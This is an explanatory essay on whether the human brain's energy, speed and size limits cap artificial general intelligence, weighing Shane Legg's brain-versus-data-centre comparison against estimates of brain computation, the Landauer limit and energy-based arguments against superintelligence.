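# Do the limits of the human brain limit artificial general intelligence?

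## The argument that human limits are not machine limits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks a typical person can. Researchers disagree about whether AI will level off near human ability or go far beyond it. One common argument that AI will go far beyond human ability treats the brain as hardware. The brain is small, runs on little power and sends signals slowly, and a machine need not share any of these features.

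Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, called the brain "a mobile processor" and compared it with a data centre, a building full of the computers on which companies train and run AI systems. He made the comparison in December 2025, in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*.

| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
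|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 watts | 200 million watts | 10 million (10⁷) |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about 1 million (10⁶) |
| Signal frequency | about 100 per second | 10 billion per second | 100 million (10⁸) |
| Signal speed | about 30 metres per second | 300 million metres per second (the speed of light) | 10 million (10⁷) |

Legg said the ratios span "six, seven, maybe eight orders of magnitude", each a factor of ten. When asked whether AI would go on to superintelligence, he said human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit of what is possible.

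The figures are approximate. Legg also mentioned 200 signals per second for the cortex, which would halve the frequency ratio, and light in an optical fibre travels at only about two-thirds of its speed in empty space. Corrections of this size still leave the machine ahead by factors of many millions. More importantly, the four rows are not four separate advantages, because power and weight both measure how much machine there is, and frequency and signal speed both measure how fast it runs. All four rows also measure what goes into thinking rather than how good the thinking is.

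A few units recur throughout the subject. A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, and a watt is one joule per second. A brain running at 20 watts therefore uses about 1.7 million joules a day, or some 400 food calories. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel carries per second, and latency is the delay before a signal arrives. A channel can have both high bandwidth and long latency, as when a lorry full of hard disks takes hours to deliver an enormous amount of data. Legg used "bandwidth" loosely to mean the frequency of signals on a channel. A higher frequency allows more bits per second, but the total also depends on how much each signal carries. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 3.2 times 1.7. Researchers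 count the computation that goes into an AI system in FLOP.

### AGI and superintelligence

AGI, by definition, only has to match people. Legg's argument is about what might come after it, which the field calls superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives working definitions of both. An AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The second definition excludes AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else.

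Under the paper's higher bar, a superintelligence must reliably do better on a problem in a year or less than tens of thousands of experts who cooperate well could do in ten years with the technology of 2010.

The date matters because if the human side may use any tool, it may use a superintelligence, and then no machine could ever beat it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of superintelligence, rely on this kind of comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. That may be true, but it could be true even if the AI did nearly all of the thinking. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, disputes the idea that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

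The formal definition behind the working ones is the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks given more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but it offers a way to think of intelligence as a continuous scale on which the human level is one point with no special status.

### Earlier versions

The British statistician I. J. Good reached a similar conclusion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) without comparing hardware. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good also believed that its builders would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. He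 therefore treated the brain as a model to learn from, while Legg treats it mostly as a set of constraints to leave behind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the hardware of brains and computers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage available online as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He set neurons that fire at most about 200 times a second against processors that run at 2 billion cycles a second. He concluded that anything the brain does in under a second must take at most about a hundred sequential steps, so the brain has to work on many things in parallel, and many useful algorithms can't be split up that way.

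Bostrom also calculated how signal speed limits the size of a thinking system. Suppose a signal must travel between any two parts of the system and back within 10 milliseconds. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, or 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds available each way. A biological system would therefore have to fit inside a ball 60 centimetres across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. At Legg's figure of 30 metres per second, the ball shrinks to 15 centimetres across, about the length of a real brain. An electronic system with the same time limit could be the size of a dwarf planet.

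The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

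Legg's table supports these three unequally. Higher frequency and faster signals support speed. More power and hardware allow more copies, which supports a collective if the copies can coordinate. Nothing in the table directly supports quality. Bostrom used evolution to argue for quality, noting that fairly small changes in brain volume and wiring separate people from the other apes, yet people have achieved vastly more. In the same passage he warned against reading too much into size, since human brains are about three and a half times as large as those of chimpanzees but only a fifth as large as those of sperm whales.

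### The four premises

To get from Legg's table to a conclusion about what machines will achieve takes four premises.

1. Energy and bandwidth tightly limit human thought.
2. Machines can escape those limits.
3. More resources yield more intelligence.
4. More intelligence achieves more in the world.

The premise about human thought is true only if low power and slow channels are what hold people back. Someone could accept every number in the table and still reject this premise. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it under the heading "Human ability is not constrained by biology". They point out that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have vastly more power over their surroundings, because knowledge and tools have accumulated. This is correct, and it shows that the brain does not fix what humanity can do. But the brain could still be a bottleneck, because the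 accumulation took many thousands of years, and at every step someone had to work out an idea with one brain and pass it on through speech or writing.

Data centres on the scale Legg described already exist, which partly confirms that machines can escape human limits. But a machine that uses ten million times the brain's power does ten million times the computation only if it does as much computation per joule as the brain. The table also leaves out some advantages. Genewein and colleagues add that a digital system can copy itself exactly, including its memories, move to better hardware, and share what one copy has learned with the rest.

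Greater resources lead to greater intelligence only if there is a method for turning computation into better answers and room for the answers to improve. This room, or headroom, is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because an attentive adult already plays it perfectly and a data centre could only draw against them. Chess turned out to have a great deal. Even in chess, as Genewein and colleagues note, adding computing power to brute-force search does not work, and the gains have come from searching more cleverly.

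The last premise concerns how much more gets done when only the thinking improves. It holds where results depend on the quality of decisions, but a better thinker gains less when results depend on materials, permission or luck.

Legg argues mainly for the first two premises and supports the third with an analogy. People cannot outrun a dragster, lift more than a crane or see further than the Hubble telescope, and Legg expects machines to surpass people in cognition too. The analogy has some force, because evolution left human bodies well short of what physics allows in speed, strength and sight, and it would be odd if the brain were the one exception. But lifting is easy to measure on a single scale, and engineers understood how to turn fuel into lifting power. The dispute is over whether anyone can turn electricity into understanding as dependably. Shortly before giving the numbers, Legg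 allows that computational complexity may keep a superintelligence from being much better than people at some things.

### AI in December 2026

The AI systems of December 2026 are above expert level in some respects and below ordinary competence in others. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the company Anthropic, coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (instances of a model that each take part of a job) for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models had attempted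 real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI and none had met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, settles on "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Under Legg's stricter test, a system that fails at any cognitive task people can typically do is not yet an AGI.

Tests are also falling behind AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates these models, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the leading model could complete tasks of about 12 hours half of the time, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test suite had few tasks hard enough to challenge it. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),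 also from METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure.

Computer chips have run at billions of cycles a second since about 2000, but for most of that time no computer could hold a sensible conversation, so fast hardware is not enough. Once researchers found methods that put the hardware to use, however, progress in mathematics and programming did not stop at the human level.

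### Three kinds of limit

People on both sides of the debate use the word "limit" for three different things. Human biology limits people, whose brains have to fit in a skull, need food and rest, and eventually die. These are the only limits a machine might escape. Physics limits every computer, because no signal can travel faster than light, a finite space holds only so much information, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. The world limits any thinker, whatever it is made of, because measurements are imprecise, some problems take too long to solve, and events take time to happen.

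Confusing limits of the world with limits of the human brain produces bad arguments in both directions. For example, a clinical trial might follow patients for five years to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks. The five years are a limit of the world, because the trial has to wait for changes in the patients' arteries. An enthusiast who mistakes this for a limit of the human brain might expect a machine thinking a million times faster than a person to do the research in under three minutes. But researchers also have to pick the drug from thousands of candidates and design the trial. Their reading speed and memory matter at that stage, and a better choice can avoid an entire failed trial. A sceptic who treats these human limits as limits of the world might conclude that faster thinking is useless in medicine because the trial takes five years anyway.

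Knowing that a limit exists also does not show how close people are to it. Genewein and colleagues list the known limits on any superintelligence, from the speed of light to the theorems of logic, and concede that the list does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor make a bolder claim. They think trained humans already come close to the best possible performance at forecasting political events and at persuading people to act against their own interests, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed counts, but expect few real-world tasks to resemble it. Their claim about how little room for improvement remains can be tested one task at a time.

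### The objection that reality is too complicated

Many critics put the point more generally: reality is too complicated for any intelligence to master. That could mean at least four things.

- The future is unpredictable. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so forecasts fail beyond some point however able the forecaster is.
- Some problems are intractable. The time needed for an exact solution grows so steeply with the size of the problem that faster computers hardly help.
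- Nobody can model living and social systems. An organism or an economy has so many interacting parts that its behaviour is hard to derive from them, and people may change what they do when they hear a prediction about themselves.
- Experiments take time. Cells divide and materials age at their own pace.

All four limits apply to people as well as to machines, so they count against machine superiority only where people already work near the limit. They also call for different evidence. Chaos and intractability have a mathematical basis that no invention will change. If most valuable tasks were chaotic or intractable, the argument's step from resources to intelligence would be doubtful. But results about intractability often describe the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often do well with a fraction of the computation. The claim about living and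 social systems partly reflects the present state of science, which a better modeller might change. Slow experiments would delay what a superior thinker could achieve, and the length of the delay depends partly on how many experiments it needs.

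## The brain's energy budget and the physical cost of computing

The claim that energy limits human thought starts from the brain's high energy use. An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports on a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues of studies that tracked glucose use with PET scans and blood flow with functional MRI. They found that a brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one, or about one extra watt on a budget of 20 watts.

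### Where the 20 watts go

Neurons signal by moving charged atoms called ions. A resting neuron pumps sodium out and potassium in to keep a voltage across its membrane. When it fires, ions rush through channels in the membrane and produce a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre. At each synapse, a junction with another neuron, the spike may release a chemical transmitter that opens channels in the receiving cell. The cells then have to pump the ions back, which uses ATP, the molecule that fuels cells.

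Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated how many spikes the energy supply of the human cortex can support. The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception, language and planning. From measurements of glucose consumption, Lennie put its total supply at 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. About half of that powers the ion pumps, and after they have kept all the cells at their resting voltage, 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute remain for spikes. One spike uses about 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules, about half of them for the currents it sets off in other neurons. Shared among 19 billion cortical neurons, the remaining supply allows an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds.

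Active neurons fire much faster than the average. Lennie counted ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. At that rate, the cortex has enough energy for a strong signal in only one neuron in 312, if all the others stay silent. The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. When Lennie changed several of them at once to lower the energy needed per spike, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, enough for strong signals in about one neuron in 53. Even then, about 98% of cortical neurons would have to be quiet at any moment. The 200 spikes a second that Bostrom compared with processor speeds is therefore a peak that neurons reach rarely and briefly.

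Other estimates divide the energy differently. Lennie attributed only about 13% of the cortex's energy to pumping ions back after spikes, whereas *The restless brain* cites estimates that 60 to 80% of the whole brain's energy goes on signalling, but advises caution about them. By Lennie's figures, a tenfold rise in the average firing rate would still more than double the cortex's energy use. Lennie suggests that this energy demand is one reason people need selective attention, since the brain can fully engage only a small part of its machinery at a time.

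A brain with more fuel would not necessarily think better. Representing things with few active neurons saves energy, and it is also an efficient code. In an epileptic seizure, far more neurons than usual fire together, and thinking breaks down.

Much of the energy used in signalling goes to moving signals from one place to another. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated computation, roughly the work of combining the signals that reach a neuron, from communication, which includes spikes and transmitter release. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts cortical computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), gave 0.2 watts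 for computation and a ratio of communication to computation of just over 20. The split depends on how energy use is counted, but communication uses far more energy than computation in both versions.

### Why evolution kept the brain there

Natural selection favours more thinking only if the benefits outweigh the need for extra food, which rises roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* gives about 249 food calories a day for the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex, and about 86 for an orangutan's 5.5 billion. A cortex of 100 billion neurons would need about 1,555 calories a day, well over half of what a typical adult eats.

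In *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) argue that the largest primates, the great apes, do not also have the largest brains because raw food yields few calories and an ape has only so many hours a day to eat. Each extra neuron and each extra kilogram of body adds to the calories an ape needs, so one that already feeds for as long as it can must give up some of one to have more of the other. They think human ancestors probably escaped this trade-off by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available.

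The anthropologist Karin Isler objected in National Geographic that the argument rests mainly on the gorilla, because females of the other great apes are smaller than women. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves and have to spend longer eating to get the same calories, which might explain their small brains without any general rule. A diet with more meat and fat might also have fed a growing human brain without cooking. These objections concern how the human brain grew, but they still leave food as the limit, and that limit has largely gone. Doubling the brain's power consumption today would take about 400 more food calories a day, roughly a large sandwich, but the brain has not had time to evolve in response.

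The need to save energy also shaped the brain's parts. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The synapse would transmit more information if each spike set off a larger current, but the actual current is the size that transmits the most information per unit of energy. Similarly, Levy and Calvert calculated that if evolution had maximised bits per joule, a neuron should need about 2,000 synaptic inputs before it fires, which is close to their separate estimate of 2,500. Evolution thus seems to have given up some capacity to save energy, whereas an engineer with cheap electricity can use more energy to gain capacity.

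### Limits of animals and limits of computers

Computers are free of the limits that food supply, skull size and the birth canal place on the brain. Their owners can give them a thousand times more power than a brain uses if the results justify the expense. Computers also don't spend energy on keeping cells alive, which takes nearly half of the cortex's energy by Lennie's estimate.

Other constraints apply to chips as much as to brains. Any computer has to get rid of its heat, and a signal in an ordinary wire uses more energy the further it travels. Moving data can take far more energy than calculating with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a 2026 paper on brain-inspired networks, reports that adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip takes about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), but fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much.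 Brains use less energy on this by storing memories in the same synapses that process signals, while most chips move numbers back and forth between a memory and a processor.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Suppose a memory cell holds one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Erasing the bit means resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before.

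1. Before the reset the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Physicists express the number of possible states, W, as an entropy, S = k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The reset lowers the cell's entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero.
2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
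3. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. To gain k ln 2, they must absorb at least Q = kT ln 2.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. At that limit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

The number of signals in the brain is far smaller. Lennie's figures imply that spikes arrive at synapses in the cortex about 5 × 10¹³ times a second (19 billion neurons, each with about 17,500 synapses and firing 0.16 times a second). A rough figure for the whole brain is 10¹⁴. If these events used the entire 20 watts, each would use 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase about 70 million bits at the Landauer limit.

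A synaptic event does more than erase one bit. It has to carry a signal over a distance and work reliably despite the thermal motion of the molecules involved, so that figure does not mean the brain is 70 million times more wasteful than it needs to be.

The limit applies only to operations that discard information. A computer that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 has discarded information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could use less than kT ln 2 per step. Engineers have not yet made one that competes with ordinary chips.

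### How much computation the brain does

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

- The mechanistic method adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what they achieve. For example, 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second at 10 FLOP each would come to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.
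- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole. Carlsmith gave it less weight, partly because it is unclear how fully the machines reproduce what these parts do.
- The limit method uses the Landauer limit as a ceiling. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, a 20-watt brain cannot be doing the equivalent of more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.
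- The communication method infers computing capacity from the bandwidth inside the brain. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. These figures are estimates of a sufficient budget, not of the smallest possible budget or of how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

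In 2020, an Nvidia V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ten of them would have reached Carlsmith's central figure, but no software existed that could make them do what a person does. A count of FLOP also leaves out memory and the speed at which data moves, which Carlsmith noted are often the bottleneck.

### How close the brain is to the physical limit

In 2022 the AI writer Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for a circuit of its size and kind. If he is right, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement in hardware by the time they match the brain.

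Cannell began by arguing that kT ln 2 is too low an estimate of the energy needed per bit in practice. A switch that uses so little energy is in the wrong position about half the time. A highly reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), more than 50 times as much.

The brain's wiring consists of axons and dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals. It has a combined length of about a billion metres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, and carries around 10 bits a second. If moving a bit by one nanometre takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the wiring needs about 1 watt.

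Cannell then estimated the energy that synapses use. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength. It does this with charged particles, and the more it uses, the less random noise matters. Matching the precision of an 8-bit number, which can take 256 values, requires about 100,000 particles and 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiplication. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, the synapses use between 0.1 and 1 watt. Wiring and synapses together need one or two watts, compared with the roughly 10 watts that Cannell took the brain to use.

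The same reasoning may explain why neurons are slow. Power rises in proportion to speed, so a brain-like circuit that ran a thousand times faster would draw about 10 kilowatts. If it were the size of a brain, it would overheat without powerful cooling. Cannell expected future AI hardware to become more like the brain, and thought that adding chips of the current kind would allow more copies of a mind to run rather than make one mind faster.

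Some critics disputed the physics. The energy that holds a bit steady does not all have to turn into heat, so reliable computing could come closer to kT ln 2 than Cannell allowed. Wires can also use less energy. A 10-gigabit Ethernet link uses 2 to 5 watts at each end to send data through 100 metres of copper cable. Counting traffic in both directions, the link uses 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per nanometre than Cannell's figure for reliable wires.

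Others accepted the physics and questioned what it proves. Cannell had estimated how efficiently the brain performs its own operations, but intelligence may not need those particular operations. Bostrom noted that some step-by-step methods are too long for slow neurons, and some of these methods may need far less work overall. For example, a programmer who must produce the sine of any angle within two steps has to store an enormous table of answers. With 200 steps, a short calculation gives the same result with almost no memory. Because neurons are slow, evolution may have filled the brain with the equivalent of such tables.

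Another critic asked whether the argument implies that every animal's brain is nearly optimal. It seems to, because Lennie's calculation treats individual rat and human synapses as alike, and Cannell's limits apply to a rat's wiring as much as to a person's. But rats cannot do algebra, so a brain can evidently be close to the limit in the energy it uses per operation and still be far from the limit in what it can understand.

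### Why estimates of efficiency differ so widely

Two recent papers differ by a factor of more than 500,000 on how much energy the brain uses relative to the Landauer limit. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, calculated that the brain uses 1.26 times the minimum energy. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, found that it uses about a million times the minimum. Three assumptions account for the difference.

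| | Ma and Guo | Sharma's central case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 624 |
| Bits erased per operation | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| Power counted | 3 watts | 20 watts | 7 |
| Energy used, as a multiple of the minimum | 1.26 | about 700,000 | about 550,000 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from what each paper counts as an operation. Ma and Guo counted arithmetic on very precise numbers and assumed that each operation erases 128 bits. Sharma divided the number of bits that a joule could erase by the number of FLOP that the brain performs per joule, which in effect treats a FLOP as one bit erasure. Sharma acknowledges that the two are not strictly comparable. Assuming 128 bit erasures per operation would shrink the gap in Sharma's central case to about 5,000.

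Ma and Guo's own count is not credible. They derived it from an estimate of the brain's storage capacity, 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, and assumed that the brain processes all of it every 50 milliseconds. The storage estimate assumes that neurons can distinguish moments as close together as the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the shortest interval that has any meaning in current physics. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, and no known process in a cell is nearly that precise. With their more conservative storage figure, which still uses the Planck time, the same formula puts the brain about 1,100 times above the limit.

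Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron computes 10⁸ times fewer bits per joule than the best possible. Cannell's factor of ten is near the other extreme because Cannell counted the energy of 100,000 particles for each synaptic multiplication, as well as the energy of the whole brain's wiring. Researchers have no agreed unit for the brain's work, so there is no single figure for its efficiency.

### Efficiency and total power

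Efficiency is the amount of computation done per joule, and total power is the number of joules available each second. A machine that is less efficient than the brain can still do more computation per second if it has enough power. Similarly, birds fly further per calorie than airliners, but an airliner crosses the Atlantic in a few hours because it carries tonnes of fuel.

According to Sharma, a data centre on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate project uses a few hundred megawatts, and companies are now planning sites of a gigawatt or more. A 1-gigawatt site draws as much power as 50 million brains. Using this ratio to compare computation requires two corrections.

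Sharma assumes that a data centre draws 1.3 watts for every watt its computers use, with the other 0.3 watts going to cooling and power conversion. That leaves about 770 megawatts for computing. On most estimates, the chips do less computation per joule than the brain. Sharma assumes that AI chips in 2026 sustain about 10¹² FLOP per joule in practice. Nvidia's figures for its R200 chip imply a peak of about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule for training with very low-precision numbers. Neither figure was measured on chips doing ordinary AI work, so the table gives the result for both.

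| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | Brain-equivalents at sustained efficiency | Brain-equivalents at peak efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 77 million | 1.4 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 770,000 | 14 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 7,700 | 140,000 |

With Carlsmith's central estimate and sustained efficiency, the figure falls from 50 million brains to 770,000. The chips' poor efficiency accounts for this 65-fold reduction, but the site still has as much raw computation as the population of a large city. Most of the spread in the table comes from uncertainty about the brain rather than about chips. These figures are not counts of minds, because raw computation achieves nothing without suitable software.

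The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency figures that Sharma cites. AI used only a minority of it. The agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. For comparison, the brains of 8.1 billion people run on about 160 gigawatts.

### Energy per task

Whether a person or an AI uses less energy for a task depends on what the comparison includes. A person might take an hour to write a text of about 750 words. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and would need about 1,000 of them for the same text. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to produce each token, and each parameter takes about 2 FLOP. At Sharma's sustained efficiency, and with the overhead for cooling, the text requires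 about 260 joules, or 0.07 watt-hours. The real figure varies with the model and the hardware.

| What the figure includes | Energy (watt-hours) |
|---|---|
| AI, writing the text directly | 0.07 |
| AI, with 100,000 tokens of reasoning and drafts first | 7 |
| Person, extra brain energy for an hour of concentration | 1 |
| Person, whole brain for an hour | 20 |
| Person, whole body for an hour | 100 |
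| Person, an hour's share of the world's energy use | 2,500 |

The AI uses much less energy than a person if it writes the text directly, but if it reasons at length, it may use more than the extra energy a person's brain needs to concentrate. The comparison changes again for long projects, where a group of AI agents that processes a billion tokens would use about 70 kilowatt-hours on the same assumptions, as much as a person's brain uses in five months. The AI rows leave out the energy used to make the chips and the time people spend checking the work. The human rows assume that the person would not otherwise have needed the energy, although people eat and heat their homes whether or not they write.

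The table also leaves out the energy used while the writer learned to write. A growing person's brain uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. One person's share of the world's energy use over the same period, which includes everything from farming to schools, is about 430,000 kilowatt-hours. A training run that drew 200 megawatts, the power of the data centre in Legg's comparison, would use about 430 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days, or about a thousand times that share.

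But raising a person produces one worker, while a trained model can run in as many copies as there are chips to hold it. Spread over a trillion tasks, the energy used in such a training run comes to about 0.4 watt-hours per task. Training therefore adds little energy per task if the model handles a large share of the world's office work, but a lot if few people use it.

### How much further hardware can improve

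Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its writers call rough, cites Epoch AI's estimate that current types of chips could become about 200 times more efficient.

Chips based on other technologies might approach the Landauer limit, which at room temperature allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one discards 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. It puts current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, six and a half orders of magnitude below the ceiling. Reversible computing could exceed this ceiling.

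Cannell's objection applies to this ceiling too. If reliable switches need 50 times the Landauer energy, the ceiling falls by nearly two orders of magnitude, and the energy used by wiring would lower it further. Cannell thought that current processors were only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. That agrees with Forethought's estimate for the present kind of chip, so they disagree mainly about what other technologies could do.

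Even the smaller improvement, a 200-fold gain, could make chips more efficient than the brain. It would take them from 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and the improved chips would be about 40 times as efficient. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the chips would still be less than half as efficient as the brain.

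The total power available to AI can grow as well. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote, and Forethought thinks that share could rise about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could also multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. Together they would give AI 300,000 times more energy without any gain in efficiency. These are physical ceilings, and Forethought set aside regulation, cost and other human obstacles that might stop the growth much earlier.

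### The energy cost of superintelligence

Some researchers turn the brain's efficiency into an argument against superintelligence. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reason that a machine cleverer than people but much less efficient than their brains would need an impossible amount of power. They multiply four numbers:

power needed = power of one brain × inefficiency of chips × number of people to outdo × margin of superiority

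One estimate of the power an artificial intelligence would need to outdo all of humanity assumes that a brain uses 12 watts and that chips are 2.7 × 10¹³ times less efficient. It multiplies these figures by 8 billion people and by a margin of 3, chosen because human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees'. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. Outdoing a single person by the same margin would still take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times that capacity.

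Almost everything depends on the inefficiency of chips. Stiefel and Coggan took that number from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail. Simulating one second in the life of 10 million neurons used 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours, and they scaled this up to a human brain. (Their figures actually give about 6.5 × 10¹², four times less than the number they used, but the correction hardly affects the conclusion.)

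The amount of computation needed to simulate a device is a poor guide to the amount needed to do its job. A supercomputer could not simulate every electron in a pocket calculator, but it can do the calculator's sums with a negligible part of its capacity. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must perform an equally complex computation. They allow that leaving out the biological detail might reduce the requirements by a factor of a thousand.

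The record of AI since 2023 is strong evidence against Stiefel and Coggan's estimate. By their formula, a machine equal to one person would need over 300 trillion watts, about 16 times humanity's total energy use, or about 300 billion watts with the thousandfold saving. The world's data centres averaged 47 billion watts in 2024. Yet AI systems now write working operating systems, and in November 2026 one helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported. No machine has yet matched every human ability, but AI systems could not do the work they already do if thinking on a chip used as much energy as Stiefel and Coggan suppose.

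With Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same formula gives a very different answer. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, a machine would draw 1 kilowatt, 50 times as much as a brain. The stricter test for superintelligence proposed by Genewein and colleagues uses groups of roughly 50,000 experts. That many machines would draw 50 megawatts, less than many existing data centres do. If the brain's work takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, they would draw 5 gigawatts, which would be a very large project but is physically possible. Whether 50,000 human-level machines could work together well enough to pass the test is a separate question.

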